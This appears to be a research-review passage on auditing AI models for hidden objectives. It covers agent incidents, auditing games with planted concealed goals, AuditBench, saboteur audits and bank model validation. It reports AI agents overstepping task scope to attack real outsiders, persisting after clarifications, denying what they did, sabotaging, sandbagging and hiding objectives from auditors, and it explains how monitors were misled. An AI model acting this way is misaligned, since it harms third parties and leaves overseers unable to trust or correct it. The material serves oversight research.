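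This is evidence against the simplest version of AISI's hypothesis, but it doesn't rule out the hypothesis altogether. The bias could have come from an earlier stage of training, or reinforcement learning could have preserved it without increasing it.

The two organisations also differ on why newer Claude models behaved better in these tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the choice as between improved training and greater awareness of being tested. In September, Anthropic credited changes to its training, and reported that adding more training tasks aimed at alignment reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. AISI says it cannot tell, because the newer models were much more likely to suspect that they were being tested for alignment, and models that suspected this generally did not attack.

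Anthropic also corrected a claim about what its models had believed. On 30 July it described the first three of its own incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude appeared to have believed that the real targets it attacked were simulated. It withdrew that view in September, saying it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". One reason was an experiment in which researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the computer output from the incident piece by piece, without the history. The copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system than the model had been during the attack. The July statement seems sincere, but Anthropic had too little evidence for it.

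Trusting a model's stated reasoning can also mislead automated checks. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, one of four incidents in Anthropic's own set, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

### OpenAI's misbehaving agents

Järviniemi and colleagues record that by September 2026 OpenAI had disclosed misbehaviour by its own agents in nine misalignment reports and in notices about incidents involving Hugging Face (a site for sharing AI models), RubyGems (a library of software packages) and DSEwiki. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, independently investigated the Hugging Face incident. Järviniemi and colleagues cite the OpenAI incidents, along with others involving models from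 Meta and Google, as evidence that attacks on real targets are not confined to one developer's models. An incident alone rarely establishes what a model was pursuing. If an agent exceeded its instructions and then falsely denied it, the denial could be an attempt to hide something or simply a bad account of its own work. These explanations have very different implications for what the model pursues, so a developer without the evidence to choose between them should say so.

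### How often models depart from what developers say

Published incidents can't show how common departures from stated aims are, because people write reports about the runs that went wrong. Some researchers have therefore tested models directly against their developers' specifications. In *SpecEval* (2025), Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues turned more than 100 statements from published specifications into test prompts, gave them to 16 models from six developers, and used the developers' own models to judge the answers. They found compliance gaps of up to 20%. This is a low standard, since a developer's model should at least satisfy the developer's own judge.

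Some departures may result from flaws in the specification. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), gave twelve frontier models situations in which two legitimate principles conflict. They found more than 70,000 cases in which the models' responses diverged significantly. If a specification doesn't say which principle comes first, a surprising answer is weak evidence that the model has some other objective.

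The models in both studies are now old, and neither study covers agents working alone for hours. Järviniemi and colleagues come closer in a second experiment, which measures whether models stay within the scope of an assigned task. They wrote 100 simulated security exercises, each with a stated target and an opening summary of failed attempts, and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

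| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given when it held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
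| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last two models have the same score for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly said it stopped because of the limits of the task or the harm, whereas GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because it expected the attack to fail. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's tendencies might have gone ahead, and GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes did.

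Several of the rates are hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89% of its runs that the results it received were fabricated, so it may act differently on the real internet. Opus 4.8 reached its text-length limit in 153 of its 200 runs and might have gone further with a higher limit. The Mythos 5 figure is easier to interpret, because the model mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of the runs where researchers read its full reasoning.

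Anthropic built its own replication of an exercise that could not be solved within its scope. In this replication, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. AISI's figures for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were 1% or less, which shows how strongly such rates depend on the scenario. A developer who reported only one of these results would give a poor idea of the risk.

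In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab, and found no confirmed sabotage. In a separate set of cyber exercises, UK AISI found that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat, and that cheating had no clear link to capability. It concluded that the details of training, including alignment training, matter a great deal.

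### Errors, over-persistence or rival objectives

Much of the evidence supports the defense that these models were trying to do what they had been asked and went about it badly. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its four incidents, and in some of them the model tried to stop. AISI also thinks that Mythos 5 was most likely trying to complete its exercise. Neither investigation found anything like the secret aims that researchers have planted in models.

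"Error" is still the wrong word for what Mythos 5 did, because the model continued after 16 clarifications and its bad arguments all favoured continuing. People who make an honest error usually change course once they have the facts, and their errors don't all favour what they were already doing.

Over-persistence, meaning a failure to stop when stopping is right, is a better description. It accounts for a model that ignores facts about harm but usually obeys a direct prohibition. But over-persistence may itself be a learned objective. A model could have learned to "complete the task within its limits" or to "complete the task, whoever is in the way". In most work nobody is in the way, so both objectives lead to the same behavior and the same reward. Similarly, the CoinRun agent looked like a coin-seeker until somebody moved the coin. If a model consistently followed the second rule across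 many kinds of work, Marks and colleagues would count that rule as an objective, and it would conflict with Anthropic's stated one.

The evidence for Mythos 5 doesn't support a conclusion that strong. It comes from cybersecurity exercises, where the task is to attack, and even there the model held back in 40% of AISI's simulated runs, though often for practical reasons. Anthropic believes the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. Testing that would require giving the model other work, such as bookkeeping or purchasing, that it could finish only by harming a third party, with no rule expressly forbidding the harm. Anthropic reports one relevant example, in which Claude Fable 5 rationalised taking part in price-fixing in a business simulation after earlier calling the practice unethical.

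A goal unrelated to the task would be harder to find in this material, because investigators looked mainly at transcripts in which the model was working hard on an assignment. Those transcripts are poor evidence of what it does without one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive is "very unlikely", and deals separately with misalignment that appears only in some contexts. That distinction fits the Mythos 5 case, where the known problem is severe and may be confined to one kind of work.

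The error with GPT-4o was OpenAI's more than the model's. OpenAI changed the reward, and training produced a model that behaved as the new reward favoured. Calling the result a lapse by GPT-4o would suggest that the model was aiming to give honest advice and failed, and there is no evidence that it had that aim.

Developers also can't dismiss bad behaviour in a test just because the model said everything was simulated. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, OpenAI found the same reasoning in 0.76% of its internal traffic from real work, where a model that reasons this way could ignore the consequences of its actions.

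## Testing whether auditors can find an unstated objective

AISI and Anthropic both investigated Mythos 5 and still differ on why it reasoned as it did, and there is no known correct answer to check their explanations against. In an *auditing game*, researchers know the correct answer because they train a model to have a particular objective or habit. Auditors who know nothing about the training then investigate the model, and the researchers grade their report. The game measures how good the auditors are at *alignment audits*, which are systematic searches for objectives that the developer did not intend. If they miss a planted objective, a clean report from them on a released model is weak evidence that it has no unintended objectives.

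### Four teams and a planted objective

Marks and colleagues ran such a game with their approval-seeking model, which exploited all 52 invented flaws in reward models although training had rewarded it for exploiting only 47. At first the model sometimes explained its odd behaviour when asked, so the researchers also trained it to be secretive. They made one of the 52 flaws a severe penalty for admitting that such flaws affect a model's behaviour, and they added hostile questioning to the training.

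The auditors began by looking for anything worrying. The organisers then planned to ask them to explain one oddity, the model's tendency to end its poems with a verse about the poem itself. To pass, a team had to trace this habit to the model's beliefs about reward models and list more than 90% of the flaws. The habit was one of the five that training had never rewarded, so the fine-tuning data contained no examples of it.

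Three teams received the model's parameters, which let them inspect its internal workings (*white-box access*). They also received about 80,000 conversations from its later training and 4.5 million stretches of pretraining text, one in 10,000 of which came from the planted documents about reward-model flaws. The fourth team, from outside Anthropic, could only send the model messages and read its replies (*black-box access*).

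| Team | Access | What led it to the planted documents | Researcher hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Parameters and data | A feature of the network's internal activity | 1.5 |
| 2 | Parameters and data | Prefilled answers, then an internal feature | 31 |
| 3 | Parameters and data, but no sparse autoencoders | Prefilled answers, then keyword searches | 10 |
| 4 | Queries only | Never found them | More than 70 |

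Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours and never found their cause. It came close at times, such as when it asked the model to rate its own sycophancy from 1 to 10 and the average answer was 8.5. But Team 4 couldn't rule out that somebody had trained each strange behaviour directly, whereas the other teams could check the training data.

Access to the data, rather than to the network's internals, probably explains why Team 3 and Team 4 got different results, although the teams also differed in size and background. Team 3 never used its white-box access. It queried the model, as Team 4 did, but it also searched the data.

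"Three teams out of four" also sounds more conclusive than it should. The organisers had planned a single team with sparse autoencoders, the tool behind Team 1's result. One member found the documents within 90 minutes, before most colleagues in California had woken up, so the organisers split the team in two. The fastest team in the table became a separate team because it had already succeeded.

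### What each technique contributed

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that expresses a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the training text that activates it most. Team 1's auditor gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and went through almost 200 of the most active features. One of them responded to text about flaws in reward models, and that text came from the planted documents.

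Team 1's feature may have matched one text about AI behaviour with another, rather than exposing knowledge hidden in the model. Marks and colleagues later entered the same sentence into an ordinary search tool that ranks documents by similarity of meaning, and a planted document came up 20th. The search tool never used the audited model, so its result didn't depend on anything hidden in that model.

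Sparse autoencoders did better than the search tool in some harder cases. If an auditor started from an example of the behaviour, such as a recipe with chocolate in it, the search usually failed, but the autoencoders' features could still lead to the documents. Two features linked to reward-model flaws were active in more than 90% of 100 ordinary questions at the point where the model begins its answer. This activity is better evidence about an objective because it connects the planted material to the model's everyday replies. Marks and colleagues conclude that the technique can help in principle, but want more blinded games before saying it helps in practice.

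*Prefilling* does not require access to the network's internals. The auditor writes the beginning of the model's answer and lets the model continue. Team 3 began answers with what looked like a private note about things the model should not mention. The model's continuation referred to reward models or training on human feedback in 11% of samples, and it described specific trained habits in 16%. These replies gave Team 3 the search terms it needed to find the documents. However, the team had already found them slightly earlier through an accident of the set-up, because the program that wrote the documents kept reusing the same invented names.

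After the game, Marks and colleagues tried further techniques, already knowing the answer. They reasoned that secrecy training had covered only the assistant's replies, so they had the model write the user's messages instead. In 1.2% of these conversations, it revealed something about the flaws, compared with 0.2% when it wrote the assistant's replies. The rate was 11.4% when it continued a passage describing the assistant in the third person. Adding random noise to the model's internal activity had little effect.

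### Why a real audit would be harder

The planted documents explicitly described the model's hidden objective, which Marks and colleagues consider a significant limitation. The sample also grouped these documents together, so an auditor who found one immediately had several. In an ordinary model, an objective would more likely emerge from many influences, and the training data might never describe it, in which case a keyword search would fail.

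The leaks may also have depended on weak secrecy training, which Marks and colleagues had to cut short for technical reasons. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model whose parameters anyone can download. Their version explained its habits under questioning until they trained it not to. It then almost never did, and having it write the user's messages or continue a third-person passage no longer worked either.

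One sparse autoencoder feature became active where the rebuilt model exploited a flaw, even though the autoencoder came from the original Llama and had never processed the planted documents. But the feature also responds to chemistry and other technical writing, and no blinded team tried to use it. An auditor who noticed it would have a lead but would still have to work out the objective.

### AuditBench

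People can play each auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which starts every investigation afresh. They gave Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They planted each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained the model not to confess, using one of two methods. The method that penalised confessions directly worked better. This produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

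The agent investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens and then offered ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess matched the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text continuation with many varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with many varied prompts | 53.2% |
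| Prefilling with many varied prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, with the agent writing its own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Altering internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools used a helper model to write the varied prompts. Without the helper, the same techniques added nothing, partly because the agent hardly used them. In two thirds of the runs that offered text continuation, the agent never tried it. Much of the improvement therefore came from using a known technique persistently, and an agent stronger than Haiku 4.5 might do that without a helper.

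Most of the gains came from models that had learned their behaviour from documents. Text continuation exposed the behaviour in more than 80% of runs on those models, probably because a model trained on documents about itself tends to reproduce them when it continues a text. The agent did worst on models that had learned from example conversations and then received the stronger training against confession, succeeding only 22.2% of the time across all the tools. Nine of the twelve added tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

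Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which of these groups best resembles future frontier models. The hardest group still seems the most natural comparison, because real training shapes behaviour mostly through examples and rewards, not through documents that describe the resulting behaviour.

White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models but lowered it where the anti-confession training was stronger. Some individual gains were much larger. One of the easiest models expressed scepticism about AI regulation, which ordinary chat exposed in 1 of 16 runs. Sparse autoencoders raised that to 8, and *activation oracles*, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity, raised it to 14. But prefilling with varied prompts reached 15 without looking inside the network.

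Some tools misled the agent. Models altered to be more honest often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time investigating those faults. In other runs, the agent had the right evidence but misread it. For example, one model grew more enthusiastic over the course of a conversation. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy. Such misreadings matter for claims about objectives because two auditors can agree on everything a model did and still name different causes.

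An auditor's detection rate, d, determines how much a clean audit is worth. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and that auditors never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, the chance becomes:

$$P(\text{hidden behaviour}\mid\text{nothing found}) = \frac{0.10\,(1-d)}{0.10\,(1-d)+0.90}$$

If an audit with a 58% detection rate finds nothing, the chance that the model has an unstated objective falls from 10% to about 4.5%. With a 22% detection rate, it falls only to 8%, so the audit should barely change anyone's estimate. AuditBench can't measure how often auditors would raise false alarms, because all 56 of its models have something to find.

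### Anthropic's test of its own audit

Anthropic included harmless models when it tested the audit it runs on new Claude models before release. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) started with a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had internal knowledge of Anthropic, and trained three copies to sabotage work inside the company. The harmless models were the starting version and a copy trained on documents derived from Claude's constitution. The saboteurs were "overt" in that nobody had trained them to hide what they were doing.

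Petri tested all five models with the settings that Anthropic uses in real audits, producing about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 different instructions. Sam Bowman, who reviews such results in those audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He put the probability above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each harmless model, so he classified all five correctly. Coin tosses would get all five right one time in 32. Bowman also found several clear examples of sabotage by every saboteur, which makes the result stronger than those odds suggest.

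On its own, the automated audit exposed only the most blatant of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual transcripts almost always flagged sabotage by the other two, but its overall report omitted those examples and its average scores barely reflected them. In a hypothetical set of 2,000 conversations, if 1,990 scored 2 for bad behaviour and ten scored 10, the average would be only 2.04. Bowman caught the other two saboteurs by reading some of the highest-scoring transcripts himself.

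The automated audit failed partly because the harmless models used for comparison behaved worse than the Claude models Anthropic releases. One of them gave a plainly false report while acting as a monitor. Treutlein and colleagues say the audit would have succeeded on its own if the comparison had been with the released Sonnet 4.5. This makes the failure less alarming, but a developer could face the same difficulty with any new model that is generally erratic.

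Treutlein and colleagues rightly conclude only that the audit would probably catch a current Claude model that was openly trying to sabotage Anthropic. The sabotaging models also misbehaved in some programming work unrelated to the company, which made them easier to catch. A model that hid its sabotage, or that behaved well whenever it recognised a test, would be much harder to catch.

### Asking the model

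The easiest way to audit a model is to ask it what it is doing. Sheshadri and colleagues measured how often the AuditBench models disclosed their hidden behaviour in reply to test prompts.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Before training against confession | After the stronger training |
|---|---|---|
| Example conversations | About 9% | About 1% |
| Documents describing it | About 51% | About 2% |

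The 51% figure is less impressive than it looks, because those models had processed descriptions of their own behaviour and could repeat them. The 9% figure is more interesting, because those models had learned only from examples and still sometimes described a tendency that their training data had never stated. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a surprising demonstration of introspection.

Even a low rate might be useful to an auditor who asks repeatedly. If each reply has an independent chance p of containing a confession, the chance of at least one in n replies is:

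$$P(\text{at least one confession}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

With 50 replies, a 9% rate gives a 99% chance of at least one confession, and a 1% rate gives about 39%. Both figures are optimistic. The published rates are averages, so some models may confess often and others never, and repeating the question doesn't help with a model that never confesses. The researchers could also recognise a true confession because they knew the answer. An auditor would have to check each confession against the model's conduct, because some could be false, like those the honesty-altered models produced.

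In the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, prompting models to admit that they were deliberately underperforming did not reliably distinguish the models that were from those that weren't. Other methods based only on outputs also had very little success.

A denial is weaker evidence than a confession. In the game run by Marks and colleagues, the model had learned that reward models penalize any admission that their flaws affect its behaviour. The objective therefore led the model to deny having it, and a model without that objective would have denied it too. Self-reports can also mislead without concealment. Mythos 5 described an attack as harmful in interviews but carried it out in the simulation. Auditors do better to treat a model's account of itself as a source of hypotheses. The model's self-rating of 8.5 for sycophancy gave Team 4 an excellent hypothesis,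 but the team never worked out whom the model was trying to please.

### What interpretability can contribute

Models are writing down less of their reasoning, so an auditor who reads only the transcript will miss more of what led to an action. This is making interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, more important. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

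Lindsey's team at Anthropic used to aim mainly at a full account of how neural networks work, by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now concentrates on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar move at Google DeepMind in 2025, away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Both teams still look inside models, but a developer can't expect to learn what its system optimizes from a complete mechanical account any time soon.

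Translating internal activity into ordinary language has worked better. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model as a pair. One copy turns a snapshot of internal activity into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the snapshot from the description alone. Training favours descriptions that lead to an accurate rebuild. The trained pairs recovered about 60% to 80% of the variation in the activity.

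The researchers then had automated auditors use this tool to investigate the approval-seeking model that Marks and colleagues had built. These auditors found the cause of the model's behaviour more often than auditors with other tools, and they could succeed without any of the training data behind it. This partly answers the main objection to the original game, where every successful team had relied on finding the planted documents.

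A description can be false even when the rebuild is accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the tool's descriptions sometimes included made-up details. For a text about a royal dynasty, a description might name a king the text never mentions. Descriptions were usually right about the general theme, and claims that recurred across neighbouring words were more reliable. They can therefore help auditors decide what to investigate, but a single description doesn't prove what a model's objective was.

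The tool has also detected signs that a model suspected it was being tested, even though it didn't write this. These signs appeared more often in tests than in real use, and less often when researchers made the tests more realistic. Both patterns would be expected if the tool works. Investigators could use these readings to help estimate how often a model recognises tests.

Lindsey says it is more urgent to improve, test and deploy tools that monitor internal activity directly because written reasoning may reveal less in future. These tools can support or weaken a claim about a learned objective, particularly when behavioural tests agree with their results, but no current tool can directly identify a network's objective.

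### Planted objectives and unplanned ones

All the success rates above come from models that researchers deliberately altered, and it is hard to know how well they carry over to objectives that arise by accident. Planted behaviours may be easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning on a narrow subject changes a small and interpretable part of a network's activity, whereas months of varied training could spread an objective's causes much more widely. In other ways, the games may be harder than auditing a model with an accidental objective. Marks and colleagues trained their model specifically to withstand interrogation, and a model that acquires an objective by accident may not have learned to hide it.

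Auditors have traced at least one unplanned behaviour to its source. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Descriptions of the model's internal activity suggested that it persistently represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training data that paired questions translated into English with answers left in the original language. The case is encouraging, but the wrong language was an obvious sign of a problem, and the auditors only had to find the cause. They would have no such sign if an objective produced sensible answers in nearly every conversation.

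Anthropic's August 2026 risk report argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive. The argument rests partly on Anthropic's experience with training processes designed to produce bad models, which by itself supports only the claim that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". The company reaches its stronger conclusion by adding its record with earlier models, an examination of how it trained the current ones, and the results of its alignment assessment. Combining several modest arguments is reasonable if they don't share the same weaknesses. But if the record with earlier models looks good because similar audits found nothing, a flaw in the audits could undermine both that record and the current assessment.

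Developers could make the games more realistic by using faults that arose by accident. A developer could give auditors an old model whose fault was discovered only after release, such as the withdrawn GPT-4o update, and see whether they find the fault without knowing what to look for. The auditors, whether people or AI agents, would have to have never heard of the episode. The developer would know the answer without having planted the fault, but could use only faults that someone had eventually noticed.

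## How banks challenge a model's claimed purpose

Unlike people who audit AI models for hidden objectives, bank validators can eventually compare a model's estimates with what happened. US regulators have spent more than 25 years working out who should make that comparison and what else they should check.

US bank regulators began with credit-scoring models. In 1997 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on them for its examiners. On 30 May 2000 it issued a bulletin on model risk that focused on validation, according to the Federal Reserve's cover letter to the 2011 guidance. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued that guidance, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which also covered how banks build, use and govern models. Bankers usually call it SR 11-7, after its Federal Reserve number, and it remained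 the US standard for 15 years.

The guidance covers both errors in models and the misuse of sound ones. For example, a bank might build a good model of mortgage defaults among salaried workers and then use it to decide whether to lend to self-employed people.

### Starting with a statement of purpose

Under the 2011 guidance, developers begin with "a clear statement of purpose" for the model, and validators later check whether it performs in line with that purpose and with the bank's actual use of it. The bank also keeps an inventory that records each model's purpose, its actual or expected use and any restrictions. If a mortgage model's stated purpose covers only salaried borrowers but the lending team has begun using it for shopkeepers, someone reading the inventory should notice the mismatch.

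In a bank, testing a model starts with the statement of its purpose. Annex XI of the EU AI Act requires AI developers to provide a comparable statement, but it doesn't itself require independent testing of the model against that statement.

The regulators also asked developers to identify, justify and document any proxies in their data. This would have helped with the hospital software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, which used medical costs as a proxy for health needs. A validator working from the statement of purpose would have asked for evidence that sicker patients always cost more, and the figures for Black patients would have contradicted that claim.

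### Who can challenge a model

Even an excellent validation report may not lead a bank to change its model. In their guidance, the Federal Reserve and OCC therefore call for *effective challenge*, which they define as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get the model changed. Effective challenge depends on those people's incentives, competence and influence.

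Suppose a trading model understates losses. A validator who can't follow the mathematics, or doesn't know how the trading desk works, probably won't find the problem. If she finds it but her bonus depends on the desk's profits, she has a reason to keep quiet. If she reports it, the head of the desk may be able to ignore her. A bank therefore needs validators with competence, the right incentives and influence, because strength in one doesn't make up for a lack of another.

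The regulators suggested that a bank could show validators have the right incentives by tying their pay to the quality of their reviews, and the right skills by hiring technically skilled people who also know the business. Influence is harder to judge from documents, so the regulators recommended looking for cases in which validation led the bank to change a model or how it used one. Internal auditors then check whether the validators have the right incentives, skills and standing.

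Developers know more about a model than anyone else, and the regulators accept in their guidance that developers may sometimes be the best people to do part of the validation. But an independent person has to review that work critically and do additional checks, because the regulators warn against relying on a developer as an objective or sole source on a model's quality. Most of the published evidence about what frontier models pursue comes from their developers, so by this standard it would need an independent reviewer.

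The Federal Reserve and OCC considered feedback from a model's users valuable but lopsided. Users see the model's results every day, but they tend to concentrate on whatever affects their own performance or pay, and they are less likely to question an output that benefits them. They may even conclude that a model is safe because the decisions based on it have turned out well for the bank.

This kind of feedback can bias a previously unbiased model. For example, a model might have 100 errors, half of which make a trading desk look better and half worse. If the traders report 40 of the 50 errors that hurt them and 5 of the 50 that help them, and the developers fix every reported error, 45 of the 55 remaining errors favour the desk. The model then makes the desk look better than it should, even though each correction was right. A year after the guidance appeared, JPMorgan Chase suffered the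 London Whale losses, which involved a new model that made the bank's risk look smaller.

### The three parts of validation

The guidance divides validation into three parts: an evaluation of *conceptual soundness*, *ongoing monitoring* and *outcomes analysis*. A model that estimates a small business's chance of defaulting on a loan within a year can illustrate all three.

Validators assess a model's conceptual soundness by asking whether its design makes sense. They read the developers' evidence for the choice of variables, compare the approach with alternatives, and check whether the businesses in the data resemble the bank's own customers. They also change the inputs to see how the model's estimates change. If a 1% fall in a firm's sales raises its estimated chance of default from 2% to 9%, the model is probably unstable. Testing extreme inputs helps validators find the limits within which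 the model works.

This part of validation is the most likely to catch a model built for the wrong target, because validators don't assume the target is right. It happens before anyone uses the model. If validators find significant deficiencies, the bank should either not use the model or use it only under very tight constraints until someone has fixed them.

Once the model is in use, the bank keeps checking that it still works as intended. The bank confirms that the input data are accurate and that nobody has changed the code without approval. It also compares the model's estimates with those of another model, which the regulators call benchmarking. Agreement is evidence for the model, but the Federal Reserve and OCC warn against taking too much comfort from it. Two models would also agree if they were built on the same mistaken assumption.

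Monitoring also covers overrides, where staff reject the model's estimate and use their own judgement. If loan officers often overrule the model and their decisions turn out better than its estimates, the model likely needs rebuilding. The bank should review every model at least once a year.

Outcomes analysis compares the model's estimates with what later happened. Suppose the model's estimated chance of default is 3% for each of 10,000 businesses. The bank should expect about 300 defaults. If businesses defaulted independently of each other, the number would rarely differ from 300 by more than about 35, so chance would be a very poor explanation for 450 defaults. But a recession hurts many businesses at once, so the validators have to work out whether the model is wrong or the year was exceptionally bad.

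*Back-testing* is a form of outcomes analysis that tests a model on data from a period the developers did not use to build it. Developers often hold back some of their data for a final test, but the regulators don't accept this as a substitute. Held-back data usually come from the same period and conditions as the rest, so the test can't show how the model performs when conditions change.

Some models forecast so far ahead that a proper back-test takes years. In the meantime, the bank should watch for early warning signs, such as missed payments in the first few months. Where it can't back-test at all, the regulators still ask it to validate the model, pay more attention to the model's limitations, and make sure that senior managers know about them.

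### A back-test, worked through

Value-at-risk, or VaR, is the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small, stated share of days. If a bank's 99% VaR for tomorrow is $10 million, the bank is claiming a 1% chance of losing more than that. A day when the loss exceeds the VaR is called an exception. The bank gets a new result every trading day, so VaR gives validators a nearly ideal case for back-testing.

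A year has about 250 trading days, so an accurate model should produce about 2.5 exceptions. The number will vary by luck. If q is the true chance of an exception on any day, and the days are independent, the chance of exactly k exceptions in a year is:

$$P(k\text{ exceptions}) = \binom{250}{k}\,q^{k}\,(1-q)^{250-k}$$

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulation, sorts the results into three zones. Up to four exceptions put a model in the green zone, five to nine in the yellow zone, and ten or more in the red zone. In the yellow zone, the bank generally has to hold more capital as the number of exceptions rises. In the red zone, supervisors presume the model is faulty.

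The formula gives the chance that a model will land in each zone:

| True share of days with an exception | Green (0–4) | Yellow (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, as the bank claims | 89% | 11% | 0.02% |
| 2% | 44% | 53% | 3% |
| 4% | 3% | 43% | 54% |

An accurate model has an 11% chance of leaving the green zone through bad luck. If losses exceed the VaR twice as often as the bank claims, the model has a 44% chance of staying in the green zone. If they exceed it four times as often, the model still stays out of the red zone in nearly half of all years.

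Moving the boundary doesn't solve the problem. If supervisors became suspicious at four exceptions instead of five, they would miss the 2% model only 26% of the time, but they would also suspect the accurate model 24% of the time.

Suppose a supervisor initially thinks a model is equally likely to be accurate or to have twice the claimed rate of exceptions. After a green year, the probability that it is accurate is:

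$$P(\text{accurate}\mid\text{green}) = \frac{0.892}{0.892+0.439} \approx 67\%$$

The supervisor has learned something but would still be unwise to rely on the model. A yellow year is more informative and raises the probability that the model is faulty to 83%.

More data would help. Over four years, or 1,000 trading days, the accurate model should have about 10 exceptions and the faulty one about 20. If supervisors suspected any model with 15 or more exceptions, they would wrongly suspect the accurate one about 8% of the time and miss the faulty one about 10% of the time. But in four years the bank will probably have changed what it trades, and may have changed the model too, so the earliest results would be out of date.

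Counting exceptions also ignores their size and timing. A loss one dollar above the VaR counts the same as a loss ten times the VaR. Four exceptions in a year leave the model in the green zone even if they all fall in the same week, although such a cluster suggests that the model adjusts too slowly when markets become turbulent. For these reasons, the Federal Reserve and OCC asked banks to look for clusters of exceptions and to test other points in the model's forecast range, such as the loss it forecasts will be exceeded on one day in twenty.

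So even with a clear result every day, a validator can't reliably use one year of data to distinguish an accurate model from one that is wrong twice as often as claimed. This is a good reason to examine a model's design as well as its results. It is also a reason to expect less from any check on a chatbot's objective, because each conversation gives a validator much less information than a day's trading does.

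### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the two regulators and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which had adopted the 2011 guidance in 2017, replaced it with a shorter text known as SR 26-2. It keeps the statement of purpose, effective challenge and the three parts of validation, but leaves banks to decide much more about how to carry them out. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a law firm's memo, compares the two texts in detail. These are the main differences:

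| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Most methods that turn data into quantitative estimates | Complex methods only, without simple spreadsheet sums or fixed rules |
| Which banks | All, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Independence | Generally, validators who neither build nor use the model | Enough independence to stay objective |
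| Regular review | At least once a year | No set interval |
| Ignoring the guidance | Could conflict with "supervisory expectations" | Draws no supervisory criticism in itself |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Out of scope |

The change on independence is smaller than it looks. Under the 2026 text, the quality of validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is, not on how the bank organises its risk department. But the Federal Reserve and OCC had already written in 2011 that independence "should be judged by actions and outcomes". A separate validation department doesn't help much if it approves everything, and someone who works alongside the developers might still challenge their model rigorously. Under both texts, the people who challenge a model need expertise, objectivity and enough standing to get it changed.

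The regulators dropped most of the practical advice that supported this principle, including the suggestion that banks tie validators' pay to the quality of their reviews. They also dropped the warning about users who rarely question results that favour them, and now describe users' input only as a benefit. That seems a mistake, because the warning placed little burden on banks and described a real bias.

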